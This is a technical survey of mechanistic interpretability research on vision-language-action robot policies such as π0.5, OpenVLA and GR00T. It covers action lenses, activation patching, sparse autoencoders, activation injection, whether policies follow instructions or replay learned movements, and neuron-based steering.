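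Layers can also differ in what they attend to. In GR00T N1.7, the action layers alternate between attention among the action tokens and attention to the VLM's output, and only every fourth layer has access to the words of the instruction. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found that the effect of changing the instruction rises and falls across the layers in the same pattern. In a text model, a peak at one layer would suggest that the layer has learned a special function, but in GR00T it may only reflect which layers have access to the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because π0.5, which lacks the periodic pattern, also differs from GR00T in other ways.

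### Reading an activation as a movement

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes an earlier activation is already in the format the output layer expects. OpenVLA writes its actions as tokens, so the method at least has a vocabulary to project onto. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used a related projection onto word vectors to find directions for steering in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. The expert in π0.5 has no vocabulary, and its last layer produces velocities.

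*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaces the logit lens with an "action lens", which applies the model's own action head to an intermediate layer of the expert and produces a movement instead of a word. The head's settings depend on the denoising step, so the lens must use the settings for that step. One action chunk gives 10 steps × 18 layers = 180 readings in π0.5 and 4 steps × 32 layers = 128 in GR00T N1.7. Like the logit lens, the action lens assumes that intermediate layers use a format the head can decode, but an early layer may encode the movement in a different one.

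A lens can also correctly read a policy's words but not its actions. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studies G0.5, a VLA that produces both. Editing the content that a word lens reads, such as which hand to use, changed the model's words but not the arm's movement. Ordinary attention carried the words, while layers that keep a running memory carried the actions. Lenses fitted on action tokens did not work, and a lens for the memory failed on test cases that it should have passed, so it's still unclear whether the action can be read from that memory. The study covers one model and 120 observations, and its rates of redirected movement come from only 35 samples.

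### Ten passes and no correct token

A language model computes each token in one forward pass, but the action expert in π0.5 starts from random noise and runs ten times to produce each chunk of actions. Researchers who patch the expert's activations therefore have to choose which of the ten passes to change and account for the noise.

Suppose a recorded run started from a noise value of −0.6 and ended at a movement of 0.4, so its ten steps added 1.0 in total. A new run starts from 0.1. If a researcher overwrites the expert's last layers with the recorded activations at every step, the steps again add 1.0, and the result is 1.1. In general,

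result = recorded action + new noise − recorded noise.

In an ordinary run, the expert recomputes the velocity at each step and so removes its own starting noise. Recorded activations cannot adjust to different noise. In simulation, Grant and colleagues reproduced the recorded action exactly when they reused the recorded noise, but two fresh draws gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, for an action vector of length 1.03. They held the noise fixed in their experiments on a physical arm, but their simulated injection experiments still contain this error.

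Scoring the result is also harder. In a language model, researchers measure how much a patch raises the score of the correct word. Wulff and Cangelosi use the flow-matching loss instead, which is the squared distance between the predicted velocity and the demonstrated one:

loss = ‖v − (A − ε)‖².

Suppose the demonstrated velocity is 1.0. With a corrupted instruction, the expert predicts 0.4, for a squared-error loss of 0.36. When researchers insert the activation from the correct instruction at one layer, the expert predicts 0.8. The loss falls by 0.32 to 0.04, so the layer matters.

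This score needs no rollout, but it counts any departure from a single demonstration as an error. If the patched policy passed an obstacle on the other side, the loss would rise even though the robot might still succeed. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim only to show where language influences the action, not that the model interprets it correctly. They also tested attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation that needs less computation. It tracked real patching well on GR00T N1.7 but not on π0.5.

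Other scores also have problems. In one injection experiment on GR00T N1.5, Grant and colleagues counted 57% of cases as redirected when they compared action vectors, but only 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity.

### Why a small error can change a discrete action

Base OpenVLA divides the range of each of an action's seven numbers into 256 bins and picks the bin with the highest score. If the range is −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, so an error of one bin hardly matters. But the bin with the second-highest score may not be next to the best one. If the arm could pass an obstacle on either side, bin 60 (a movement of −0.53) and bin 190 (+0.49) might have almost equal scores.

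Suppose the output matrix has rows (2, 1) for bin 60 and (1, 2) for bin 190, and the activation is (1.00, 0.98). The scores are 2.98 and 2.96, so bin 60 wins and the arm moves left. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation as (0.98, 1.01). The squared error is less than 0.1% of the activation's squared length, but the scores are now 2.97 and 3.00, so bin 190 wins and the arm moves right.

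The model then takes the wrong token as input when it produces the next one. If each of the seven tokens independently had a 10% chance of changing, only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of actions would keep all seven.

When Grant and colleagues inserted SAE reconstructions into base OpenVLA, success fell to 0% at every layer except the last, although the SAEs explained 87% to 96% of the variance. In OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, they report 99.2% success with an SAE inserted, but the average over all layers and suites was 80.1%, compared with 95.4% for the unmodified policy.

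Grant and colleagues conclude that the action format determines whether SAEs can be used. The comparison supports this, but the two models also differ in other ways. For example, OFT predicts eight actions in a single pass, so it never feeds a wrong token back into itself. If bin selection is the main problem, the exception at the last layer is puzzling, because an error there directly affects which bin is chosen. Errors that grow through later layers may matter just as much.

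### Averaging over the action chunk

π0.5's expert keeps a separate vector for each of the 50 actions in a chunk. An SAE can encode each vector separately, or it can encode their average and write the same reconstruction into all 50 slots. The second option, called mean-pooling, is cheaper and gives one list of features per chunk.

π0.5's average success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3% with mean-pooling, even though the SAE explained over 95% of the variance. With a separate code for each token, average success was 81.3%.

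For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is +10 or −10, depending on the scene. The second is +0.2 in the first half of the chunk and −0.2 in the second half, and the gripper closes when it turns negative. The total variance is 100 + 0.04. Averaging over the chunk sets the second number to 0, which still leaves 99.96% of the variance explained, but the gripper never closes. A mean-pooled SAE learns to reproduce the averaged activation, and if its reconstruction is scored against that average, the score leaves out even the 0.04 lost by averaging.

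SAE training penalises errors by their size, so an SAE can lose a direction that has little variance even if the policy depends heavily on it. Grant and colleagues think the information lost in π0.5 is the phase of the movement, such as whether the arm is approaching the object or already handling it.

An earlier workshop version of their study, covering three models, called per-token processing essential. The results for five VLAs are more mixed. The table gives average success with the reconstruction inserted, and the last column gives the share of variance that the per-token SAE did not explain.

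| Model | Untouched policy | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE | Per-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.8% |
| SmolVLA (expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action layers) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 1.0% |

X-VLA's per-token SAE has about a ninth of the reconstruction error of OFT's, yet inserting it lowers the policy's success rate by 45 points, compared with 15 for OFT. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to which SAE is safe to insert. SmolVLA's insensitivity to pooling may be partly due to where its SAE is hooked in, since the SAE replaces only the feed-forward contribution and leaves the rest of the stream intact.

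Whether pooling works also depends on the signal being pooled. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added the missing difference to the activations of X-VLA's language pathway. This restored the chosen task in 50 of 90 episodes. The count was 54 when they first passed the activations through a per-token SAE, but only 2 when they used a mean-pooled SAE and an averaged difference. X-VLA thus seems to tolerate averaging over its action tokens, but averaging destroys its instruction signal.

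Allowing more active features is another repair. In a separate test on two of π0.5's expert layers, per-token SAEs with 32 active features gave a 45% success rate across all suites. With 128, the rate was 85%, nearly the same as for the unmodified policy. With mean-pooled SAEs, it stayed near zero at both settings. Using 128 active features also means there are four times as many to interpret for each activation.

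### Two ways to write features back

After editing an SAE's features, a researcher can put the result back into the network in two ways. If h is the original activation, z its features, z′ the edited features and D the decoder matrix, then, leaving out constant terms,

replacement: h′ = Dz′
residual write-back: h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

Replacement discards whatever the SAE did not reconstruct, while residual write-back keeps it. Suppose the activation h is (3.0, 4.1), and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 4) using one feature for each number. Removing the second feature gives (3, 0) with replacement and (3.0, 0.1) with residual write-back. With a mean-pooled SAE, residual write-back adds the same change to every slot, which preserves the differences between slots.

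With mean-pooled SAEs, switching from replacement to residual write-back raised the success rate from 0% to 73.3% in OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA, based on one matched test per model. Grant and colleagues report no such result for π0.5.

The low replacement figures for GR00T and X-VLA are hard to reconcile with the high averages in the table, which Grant and colleagues say they also obtained by replacement. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that these two models tolerate mean-pooling only with residual write-back. It is therefore well established that mean-pooling damages π0.5 and OFT, but less certain that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate it.

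Residual write-back is better for changing one feature without breaking the policy, but it is a weak test of whether the SAE has captured what the policy needs. If z′ equals z, then h′ equals h, so the policy's behavior is unchanged even when the SAE is useless. Testing the SAE itself requires replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction.

### Why claims need rollouts, and what they cost

The damage from mean-pooling appeared only when the edited policy controlled a robot through whole episodes, not in the reconstruction scores. A small error in one chunk may disappear when the policy receives new images, or it may move the arm into positions that never occurred in training. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* identifies the resources needed for such closed-loop tests as one of the main obstacles to transferring tools from language models to VLAs.

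Testing every site is impractical. π0.5's expert has 18 layers, 50 action slots and 10 denoising steps, which makes 9,000 places to patch. At 20 rollouts each, a single task would require 180,000 rollouts. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts in total. They used about 10,000 A100 GPU-hours, including the time to train more than 520 SAEs, and stored over seven terabytes of data.

Running only a few rollouts saves money but gives imprecise success rates. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, a success rate from 20 rollouts has a standard error of nine points. Measuring the difference between two such conditions with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 500 rollouts of each. Results also depend on the starting positions. On one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed in all 25 episodes from one range of random seeds but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. An intervention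 tested on different seeds from its baseline could therefore seem to have a large effect when it has none. In practice, researchers use offline scores, which take little compute, to choose a few sites, then test those in rollouts with the same starting positions in each condition.

A lower success rate is weak evidence for a specific mechanism, because almost any damage to the policy makes a robot fail. The evidence is stronger if a random change of the same size does less harm, or if the robot instead does what the researcher predicted.

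### What robot training does to the VLM

Most VLAs start out as VLMs, so researchers could save a lot of work if findings about the VLM still held after robot training. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 and OpenVLA at three stages: the original VLM, the model after general robot training, and the model after further training on LIBERO tasks.

They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two networks, with one row per input and the average subtracted. Then

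CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose three scenes have the activations −1, 0 and 1 in the first network and −2, 0 and 2 in the second. CKA is 4² / (2 × 8) = 1, because the arrangement is the same apart from scale. If the second network has 1, −2 and 1 instead, CKA is 0.

Text representations changed most in π0.5 but stayed comparatively stable in OpenVLA, where representations of images, and of images and text combined, changed more. So there is no general rule about which of the VLM's representations change least. CKA also cannot show whether a model has become better or worse at understanding an instruction. Shi and colleagues averaged over all image tokens or all text tokens before comparing representations, which can hide changes at single patches, and they had no baseline from random features.

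Grant and colleagues studied a later step, the fine-tuning of base OpenVLA into OpenVLA-OFT. They gave both models the same images and compared the average activations at each layer. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 but fell to between 0.92 and 0.94 at the last layer. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the late layers. But if the activations share a large component across all inputs, their averages can stay similar even when fine-tuning has changed how the activations differ between inputs.

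Probes and SAEs fitted on the original VLM need retesting on the VLA, and sometimes on each new robot. At X-VLA's first layer, an SAE trained on LIBERO explained 99% of the variance in LIBERO activations, but only 34% in activations from a different simulated arm. At the middle layers, SAEs trained on LIBERO explained none of the variance in the other arm's activations.

Shi and colleagues blocked attention between groups of tokens to find out which information the actions depend on. On LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs the instruction, π0.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time even when its action tokens could not attend to the words. Success fell to 11.5% when the researchers instead blocked attention between words and images inside the VLM. Together, these results suggest that on this suite the image tokens take in information from the instruction and pass it on to the actions. Shi and colleagues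 interpret π0.5's reliance on image tokens differently, as a limit on the role of language. Someone who had tried only the first block could have concluded that the policy ignores language. In OpenVLA, blocking attention from the actions to the prompt reduced success to 0% on every suite.

Results on LIBERO's ten long tasks call for some caution in interpreting such attention blocks. Blocking attention between words and images reduced π0.5's success from 93.5% to 0%, but also blocking the action tokens from attending to the words raised it to 71.5%. The second block cannot give the policy more information, so the drop to 0% must come at least partly from activations that did not occur in the action expert's training.

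## Do robot policies follow instructions or replay learned movements?

Policies that succeed on over 90% of LIBERO's standard tasks often fail when the objects are moved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on three LIBERO suites after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Success averaged 31.7% for π0.5, 9.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7.5% for π0. All three score between 94% and 97% on standard LIBERO.

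A policy that fails in unfamiliar layouts may be finding the named object in the image and planning a movement towards it, but unreliably. Or it may be recognising the task and replaying a movement from its training, towards where the object used to be. Standard LIBERO can't distinguish between these explanations because the objects start close to where they were in the demonstrations, so both methods bring the arm to the same place.

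### Where the arm goes when an object moves

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, noticed that the target object in LIBERO-Object is at the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top right corner in the other five. Li gave the policies the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every corner target. These instructions were wrong for most of the tasks, yet π0 succeeded 94% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 99%. When Li moved the targets to other places, both fell to 0%, as did two other VLAs. The arm went to the old location, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket. Li concludes that π0 maps an object's name to the place where that object stood in the demonstrations.

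Either the look of the scene or the words of the instruction could trigger such a movement. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues used five tasks from the same suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one condition they moved the requested object, and in the other they left the scene unchanged and requested a different object in it. In the table, "old place" means an object's location in the demonstrations for its own task.

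| Model | Object moved: closes at its old place | Object moved: closes on the object | New request: closes at the scene's usual target | New request: closes at the requested object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
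| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA (a VLA built for speed) mostly act according to the scene rather than the instruction. π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a π0 variant that outputs compressed action tokens) respond to the instruction, but usually by moving to a learned location. Only π0.5 sometimes reaches the object after it has been moved.

The learned movement can still adapt to the scene, however. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 follows a target shifted by 10 cm. In nine further tests, they both swapped and shifted two objects. Each time, the arm tracked the shifted object that now occupied the learned place, rather than the one named in the instruction. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects a familiar movement and vision then adjusts it to what is nearby. Across 381 rollouts with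 various changes to the task, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69%, did roughly what the change required in 27%, and lost coherent movement in 4%.

How far an object has moved also matters when no other object takes its old place. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects from LIBERO-Goal to new positions and left their old places empty, so exact replay of learned movements would have missed every object. π0.5 reached all the objects that were less than 20 cm from their old places, 55% of those at 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those farther away.

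Some policies still work well when objects are in new positions. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), π0's success rate on a dish-cleaning task fell only from 87% to 85% when the objects were placed randomly. π0 failed completely in Li's test but not in this one, so its architecture alone can't explain the failure.

### When the instruction matters

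Grant and colleagues removed the instruction. The table shows success with the correct instruction, then with an empty one, for the combinations they report.

| Model | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.8% → 12% | 99.2% → 96% | 92.4% → 58% | – |
| X-VLA | 98.8% → 10% | 98.8% → 60% | 95.6% → 48% | 87.6% → 28% |
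| GR00T N1.5 | 97% → 0% | 93% → 70% | – | 83% → 67% |
| SmolVLA | – | 89.2% → 0% | – | – |

Success falls most on the goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task. Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters mainly when the scene does not determine the goal.

SmolVLA is an exception. Without an instruction, it failed in all 500 episodes on the suite that OpenVLA-OFT completes almost perfectly. It also failed in all 12 episodes with an empty, one-token or irrelevant instruction, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the correct one. An empty instruction is unusual as well as uninformative, so a failure doesn't prove that the policy needed the words' meaning. On the easy tasks of MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, the success rate of a different SmolVLA checkpoint dropped only from 85% to 82%.

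A policy can also respond to an instruction without understanding all of it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. They also changed the object's name, found no significant difference in the gripper's final position, and inferred that π0.5 doesn't use the name to decide where to go. That inference conflicts with the first table, where a new name usually sends π0.5 to a different place. The final position may be a poor measure, because every task in the object suite ends at the basket, whichever object the arm picks up.

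### Which words change the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi made smaller changes to the instruction, using 10,000 time steps from demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" to "right"), named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the whole instruction. They then estimated how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the change in the predicted movement.

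Reversed directions had the largest effects, especially at layer 1 in π0.5 and at layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T N1.7. GR00T responded mostly in its first ten layers or so, while π0.5 responded in its earliest layers, around layer 6, and again after layer 12. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which fits the results with empty instructions. In a scene with two plates, "left" or "right" determines which one the robot should use, whereas naming an absent object gives it no other target.

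These effects don't show that the models understood the new direction, because the score would also count a correct move to the right-hand plate as an error.

Wulff and Cangelosi obtained most of these results with attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut. If M is the loss, the estimate is

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · ∇M,

where ∇M is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation in the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all layers.

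The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose a later layer takes the activation a and outputs max(0, a), and the loss is the squared distance between this output and 1. The corrupted activation is −0.5, so the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Replacing it with the clean activation, 1, reduces the loss to 0, so the true effect is −1. But near −0.5, a small change in a doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0.

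The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, attribution patching estimated the largest positive effect of any change, while true patching measured a negative one. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation effect like the one in the example, and suggest that errors accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since GR00T's action module has 32 layers and π0.5's expert has only 18. The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 therefore still need to be confirmed with true patching.

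### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues tested the replay explanation more directly with activation injection. They ran a policy successfully on task A and saved its activations at every time step. They then started task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at each step replaced the policy's activations with those saved from the same step of task A. In π0.5, they replaced the activations of the expert's last two layers at all 50 action positions. They reasoned that the arm should perform task A on the objects in scene B if the activations represented a task, but follow its path from task A if they represented a learned movement.

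To score the result, they compared the direction of each action with the actions from normal runs of A and B:

Δ = cos(injected action, action in A) − cos(injected action, action in B).

The override rate is the share of steps that favour A, leaving out near-ties:

override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05).

Suppose the arm moves left (−1, 0) in A and forward (0, 1) in B. If the injected action is (−0.8, 0.6), its cosine is 0.8 with A's action and 0.6 with B's, so Δ is 0.2 and the step counts as an override. An action halfway between the two directions would be a tie.

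| Model | Override rate | Share of ties | Override rate including ties | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 60.0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 20.9% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | No tie rule | 52.1% | 0% |

These rates are hard to compare. X-VLA's 99.8% covers only 40% of its steps. GR00T's two figures that involve ties come from the gripper's velocity instead of the action vector. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for expert injection and 25.6% for VLM injection. The expert figure is the fairer comparison with π0.5, although SmolVLA's injections replace only the feed-forward part of each layer.

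Random vectors of the same size, injected at the same layers of π0.5, gave an override rate of 45.5%, close to chance, so the content of the saved activations matters. But a high override rate doesn't mean the arm follows the whole path. In a test where normal injection gave 100%, shuffling task A's time steps still gave 87%. When Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths, the injected path was closer to A's than to B's in 91% of episodes on the goal suite and 86% on the spatial suite, but only 46% on the long tasks.

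### How much of the override follows by construction

Once the last two layers of π0.5's expert hold task A's activations, only the output step remains, so task B's image and instruction can no longer affect the predicted velocity. Grant and colleagues confirmed that if the starting noise also matches, the expert outputs exactly the action from task A.

We can't tell from the 99.6% override rate whether π0.5 found the soup in task A's picture or recalled its usual place, because a policy that located objects perfectly would give the same result. In task A, such a policy would see the soup 17 cm from the left edge and compute a movement to that point. Inserting that movement into task B would send the arm to the same point, wherever the soup was in that task.

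For the same reason, it doesn't establish Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the policy stores movements in absolute workspace coordinates. In these tests, π0.5 outputs changes in the gripper's position, so repeating them from a similar starting pose moves the gripper to a similar place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates might instead be relative to the scene. Shifting the entire scene would help settle this, but they did not try it.

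Mixing the saved and live activations lets the current scene keep some influence. With 25% from task A, 4 of 35 episodes followed A more closely than B; at 50%, 34 did. Mixing doesn't guarantee this result, but the result still comes from the last two layers, after the network has nearly finished processing the image.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, a physical robot arm, with a π0.5 model that they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. One task was to stack a grey block on a blue one, and another was to put a plush toy in a bowl. When they injected the block task under the toy instruction, the arm did the block task in 26 of 26 rollouts. When they injected the toy task under the block instruction, it did the toy task in 18 of 26, and the failures began when it could not grasp the soft toy. The arm never switched tasks without an injection, and it switched in only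 one of 48 rollouts with random vectors.

They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position and injected the saved activations again. In 50 of 50 rollouts, the arm went to the recorded position and released there, after closing its gripper on empty air or on the wrong block. Because they again replaced the last two layers, and this time matched the noise too, the arm was almost bound to repeat the recorded actions. The result without the injection is more informative. The ordinary policy reached the displaced object when given the instruction for the recorded task, so on this robot the injection caused the failure to follow the object.

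### Changing the task earlier in the network

Edits at earlier layers are better evidence, because the rest of the network can still combine them with the current picture. Grant and colleagues repeated their X-VLA filler-word test on π0.5, this time editing the VLM's activations at the filler words. Adding a single direction at layer 2 restored the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 without an edit and 6 with a random direction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. Some of the successful edits needed a different vector for each word.

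Early activations at the instruction can therefore select a task. But the objects were in their usual places, so the edit could have made the policy either find a particular object or replay the movement it learned for that object.

Li found evidence for the movement in π0. For each task, he averaged the activations at the instruction's words over 20 demonstrations to obtain a tensor T. With a blank instruction, π0 succeeded on 16% to 28% of tasks, depending on the suite. Adding T raised this to between 81% and 94%. Li then combined tasks that π0 had learned separately, such as picking up the cream cheese and putting a bowl on the cabinet. If T₁ and T₂ belong to the two tasks, his edit simplifies to

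new activation = old activation + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂),

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. This favours the first task at the start and the second at the end. Success on 20 new combinations rose from 9% to 83%. Simply switching from one instruction to the other partway through achieved 69%, so much of the gain doesn't require access to the activations.

In one combination, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle elsewhere in the scene. Using the activations and word vectors for the wine bottle, π0 picked up the juice. The average success rate across four such tasks was 85%. The wine bottle's activations thus led the arm to the bottle's old position, even though the bottle was visible and within reach.

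Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, separated the role of an object's identity from that of its location in π0.5 and two other open VLAs, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. They varied the instruction and the layout independently, and used the same noise for both runs in each pair.

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the apple", with the apple on the left and a banana on the right. The researchers insert an activation from a run with the same instruction but the fruits' positions swapped. The arm should go right if the activation carries the target's location, and still go left if it carries only the target's identity. In another test, they insert an activation from a run with the instruction "pick up the banana" and the banana on the left. An activation that carries the identity should send the arm right, to where the banana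 is in the current run, while one that carries the location should leave it going left.

Swann and colleagues patched activations and found that those at the object's name in early and middle layers determine which object the robot selects. In later layers, activations at other words carry the object's location, as do those at image tokens in π0.5. These models can thus use an object's identity to find its location in the current scene, which a policy that only recalled a learned location could not do. The researchers patched only the first time step of each episode, before any feedback from the movement.

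They also measured which VLM layers supply this information to the action expert. In π0.5, replacing what the expert receives from three adjacent layers moved the predicted path more than 70% of the way toward the other target. When they let the expert attend only to layers 14 to 16, a physical robot succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full model.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

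π0.5 can find the named object, but the arm usually goes to the object's old location. Zhang and colleagues found that this happens because the instruction has two competing effects. The image tokens can take in the object's name and pass its current location to the action expert, and the action tokens can also attend directly to the words. Shi and colleagues had blocked these two routes on standard tasks, where both lead to the same place. Zhang and colleagues blocked them after moving the object.

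| Blocked route | Gripper first closes on the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Instruction to image tokens | 0 of 200 |
| Instruction to action tokens | 64 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 |

These counts exclude cases where the moved object happened to be in another task's usual place. The route through the image therefore helps the arm reach the object, while the direct route pulls the arm towards the object's old place. Blocking attention can disrupt a network in many ways, but disruption alone is unlikely to make a robot better at reaching moved objects. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached objects in their usual places in 199 of 200 episodes.

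In π0, neither block led the arm to the moved object. Attention from the object's name to the object was also below the average for the image, whereas in π0.5 it was about six times the average. The same failure can therefore have different causes. π0 seems not to locate the named object, while π0.5 often locates it but goes elsewhere. The results for π0.5 also vary by object. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, it attended little more to the right object than to others, and blocking the direct route did not help.

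Zhang and colleagues used this finding to correct the movement at run time. They computed how much each route changes the velocity in flow matching, amplified the contribution of the image route and removed that of the direct route:

corrected velocity = v + 5v_image − v_direct.

π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on the object suite with moved objects, but fell slightly on standard LIBERO, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The factor of 5 was chosen using tasks and starting positions that partly overlap with the evaluation, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

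In the training demonstrations, an instruction nearly always goes with the same kind of movement. Recalling the movement therefore fits the data as well as finding the object does, so policies can learn to do both. Because object and location are entangled in the demonstrations, it is also harder to identify which of the two an activation represents.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity. When Chen and colleagues trained on 25% to 100% of the original data, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the standard tasks. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in visibly different scenes, and trained on matching pairs together. π0.5's success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a physical UR5e arm, with the total number of demonstrations held fixed,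 success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials.

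## Can internal features be used to steer a robot or predict its failures?

Zhang and colleagues changed where π0.5 reached by amplifying one route through the network. Other researchers edit a feature in the activations, such as a single neuron, a direction, an SAE feature or a larger subspace. If these edits work, a user could make a robot carry a cup lower without retraining it. But the user could also change the instruction or limit the arm's commands, so steering has to work better than either of these. It also has to work in scenes that weren't used to find the feature, which is far from certain in policies that replay learned movements.

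### Neurons that translate into words

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + …

The weights f are the activations of individual neurons and depend on the input x, while the value vectors v are the same for every input. As in the logit lens, the output matrix can turn each value vector into a list of words. In layer 14 of PaliGemma, for example, one value vector gives "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer before and after robot training and found recognisable patterns at similar rates, even though the trained policy outputs only actions.

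One steering method is to pick a group of neurons whose associated words share a theme, such as slowness, and fix their activations at a constant. Raising a neuron's activation from 0.5 to 10, for example, adds 9.5 times that neuron's value vector to the layer's output.

One experiment tested steering in OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks. Steering with groups of "fast" neurons produced gripper movements that were 28% larger on average than steering with groups of "slow" neurons. The effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so some settings had almost no effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the fast neurons sped the arm up or the slow ones slowed it down.

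Häon and colleagues tested steering on a UR5 arm and included an unsteered baseline. They fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in lifting height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. Over ten rollouts per condition, steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and steering with the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements, while the "high" and "fast" neurons differed little from the baseline. Adding a word to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering, and random neurons had little effect. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered policy's actions, while the researchers recorded what each steered version would have done. If the arm had followed the steered actions, it might have drifted into positions where the effect disappeared.

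The demonstrations already contained both behaviours, so steering only had to select one. Häon and colleagues also warn that the same value vector can have different effects across models and tasks.

### Making the smallest change

Fixing a neuron at a constant pushes the policy even when it is already doing what the user wants. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid this by borrowing two ideas from control theory, an observer that estimates a quantity and a controller that corrects it. Their observer is a linear probe on x, the average activation over all tokens at one layer of the VLM:

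estimate = W · x + b.

If the estimate is above the allowed maximum, the controller adds the following vector to every token:

u = (maximum − estimate) × W / ‖W‖².

The same formula applies when the estimate is too low, with the minimum in place of the maximum, and u is zero when the estimate is within the range. For example, if W is (3, 4), b is 0 and x is (2, 1), the estimate is 10. If the maximum is 5, u is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which moves x to (1.4, 0.2) and the estimate to 5. This is the smallest change that works, because moving x at right angles to W as well would lengthen u without affecting the estimate.

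The formula guarantees only the probe's output. *ObserverBench* (2026) notes that an observer can estimate a quantity correctly and still direct the intervention in an unhelpful way.

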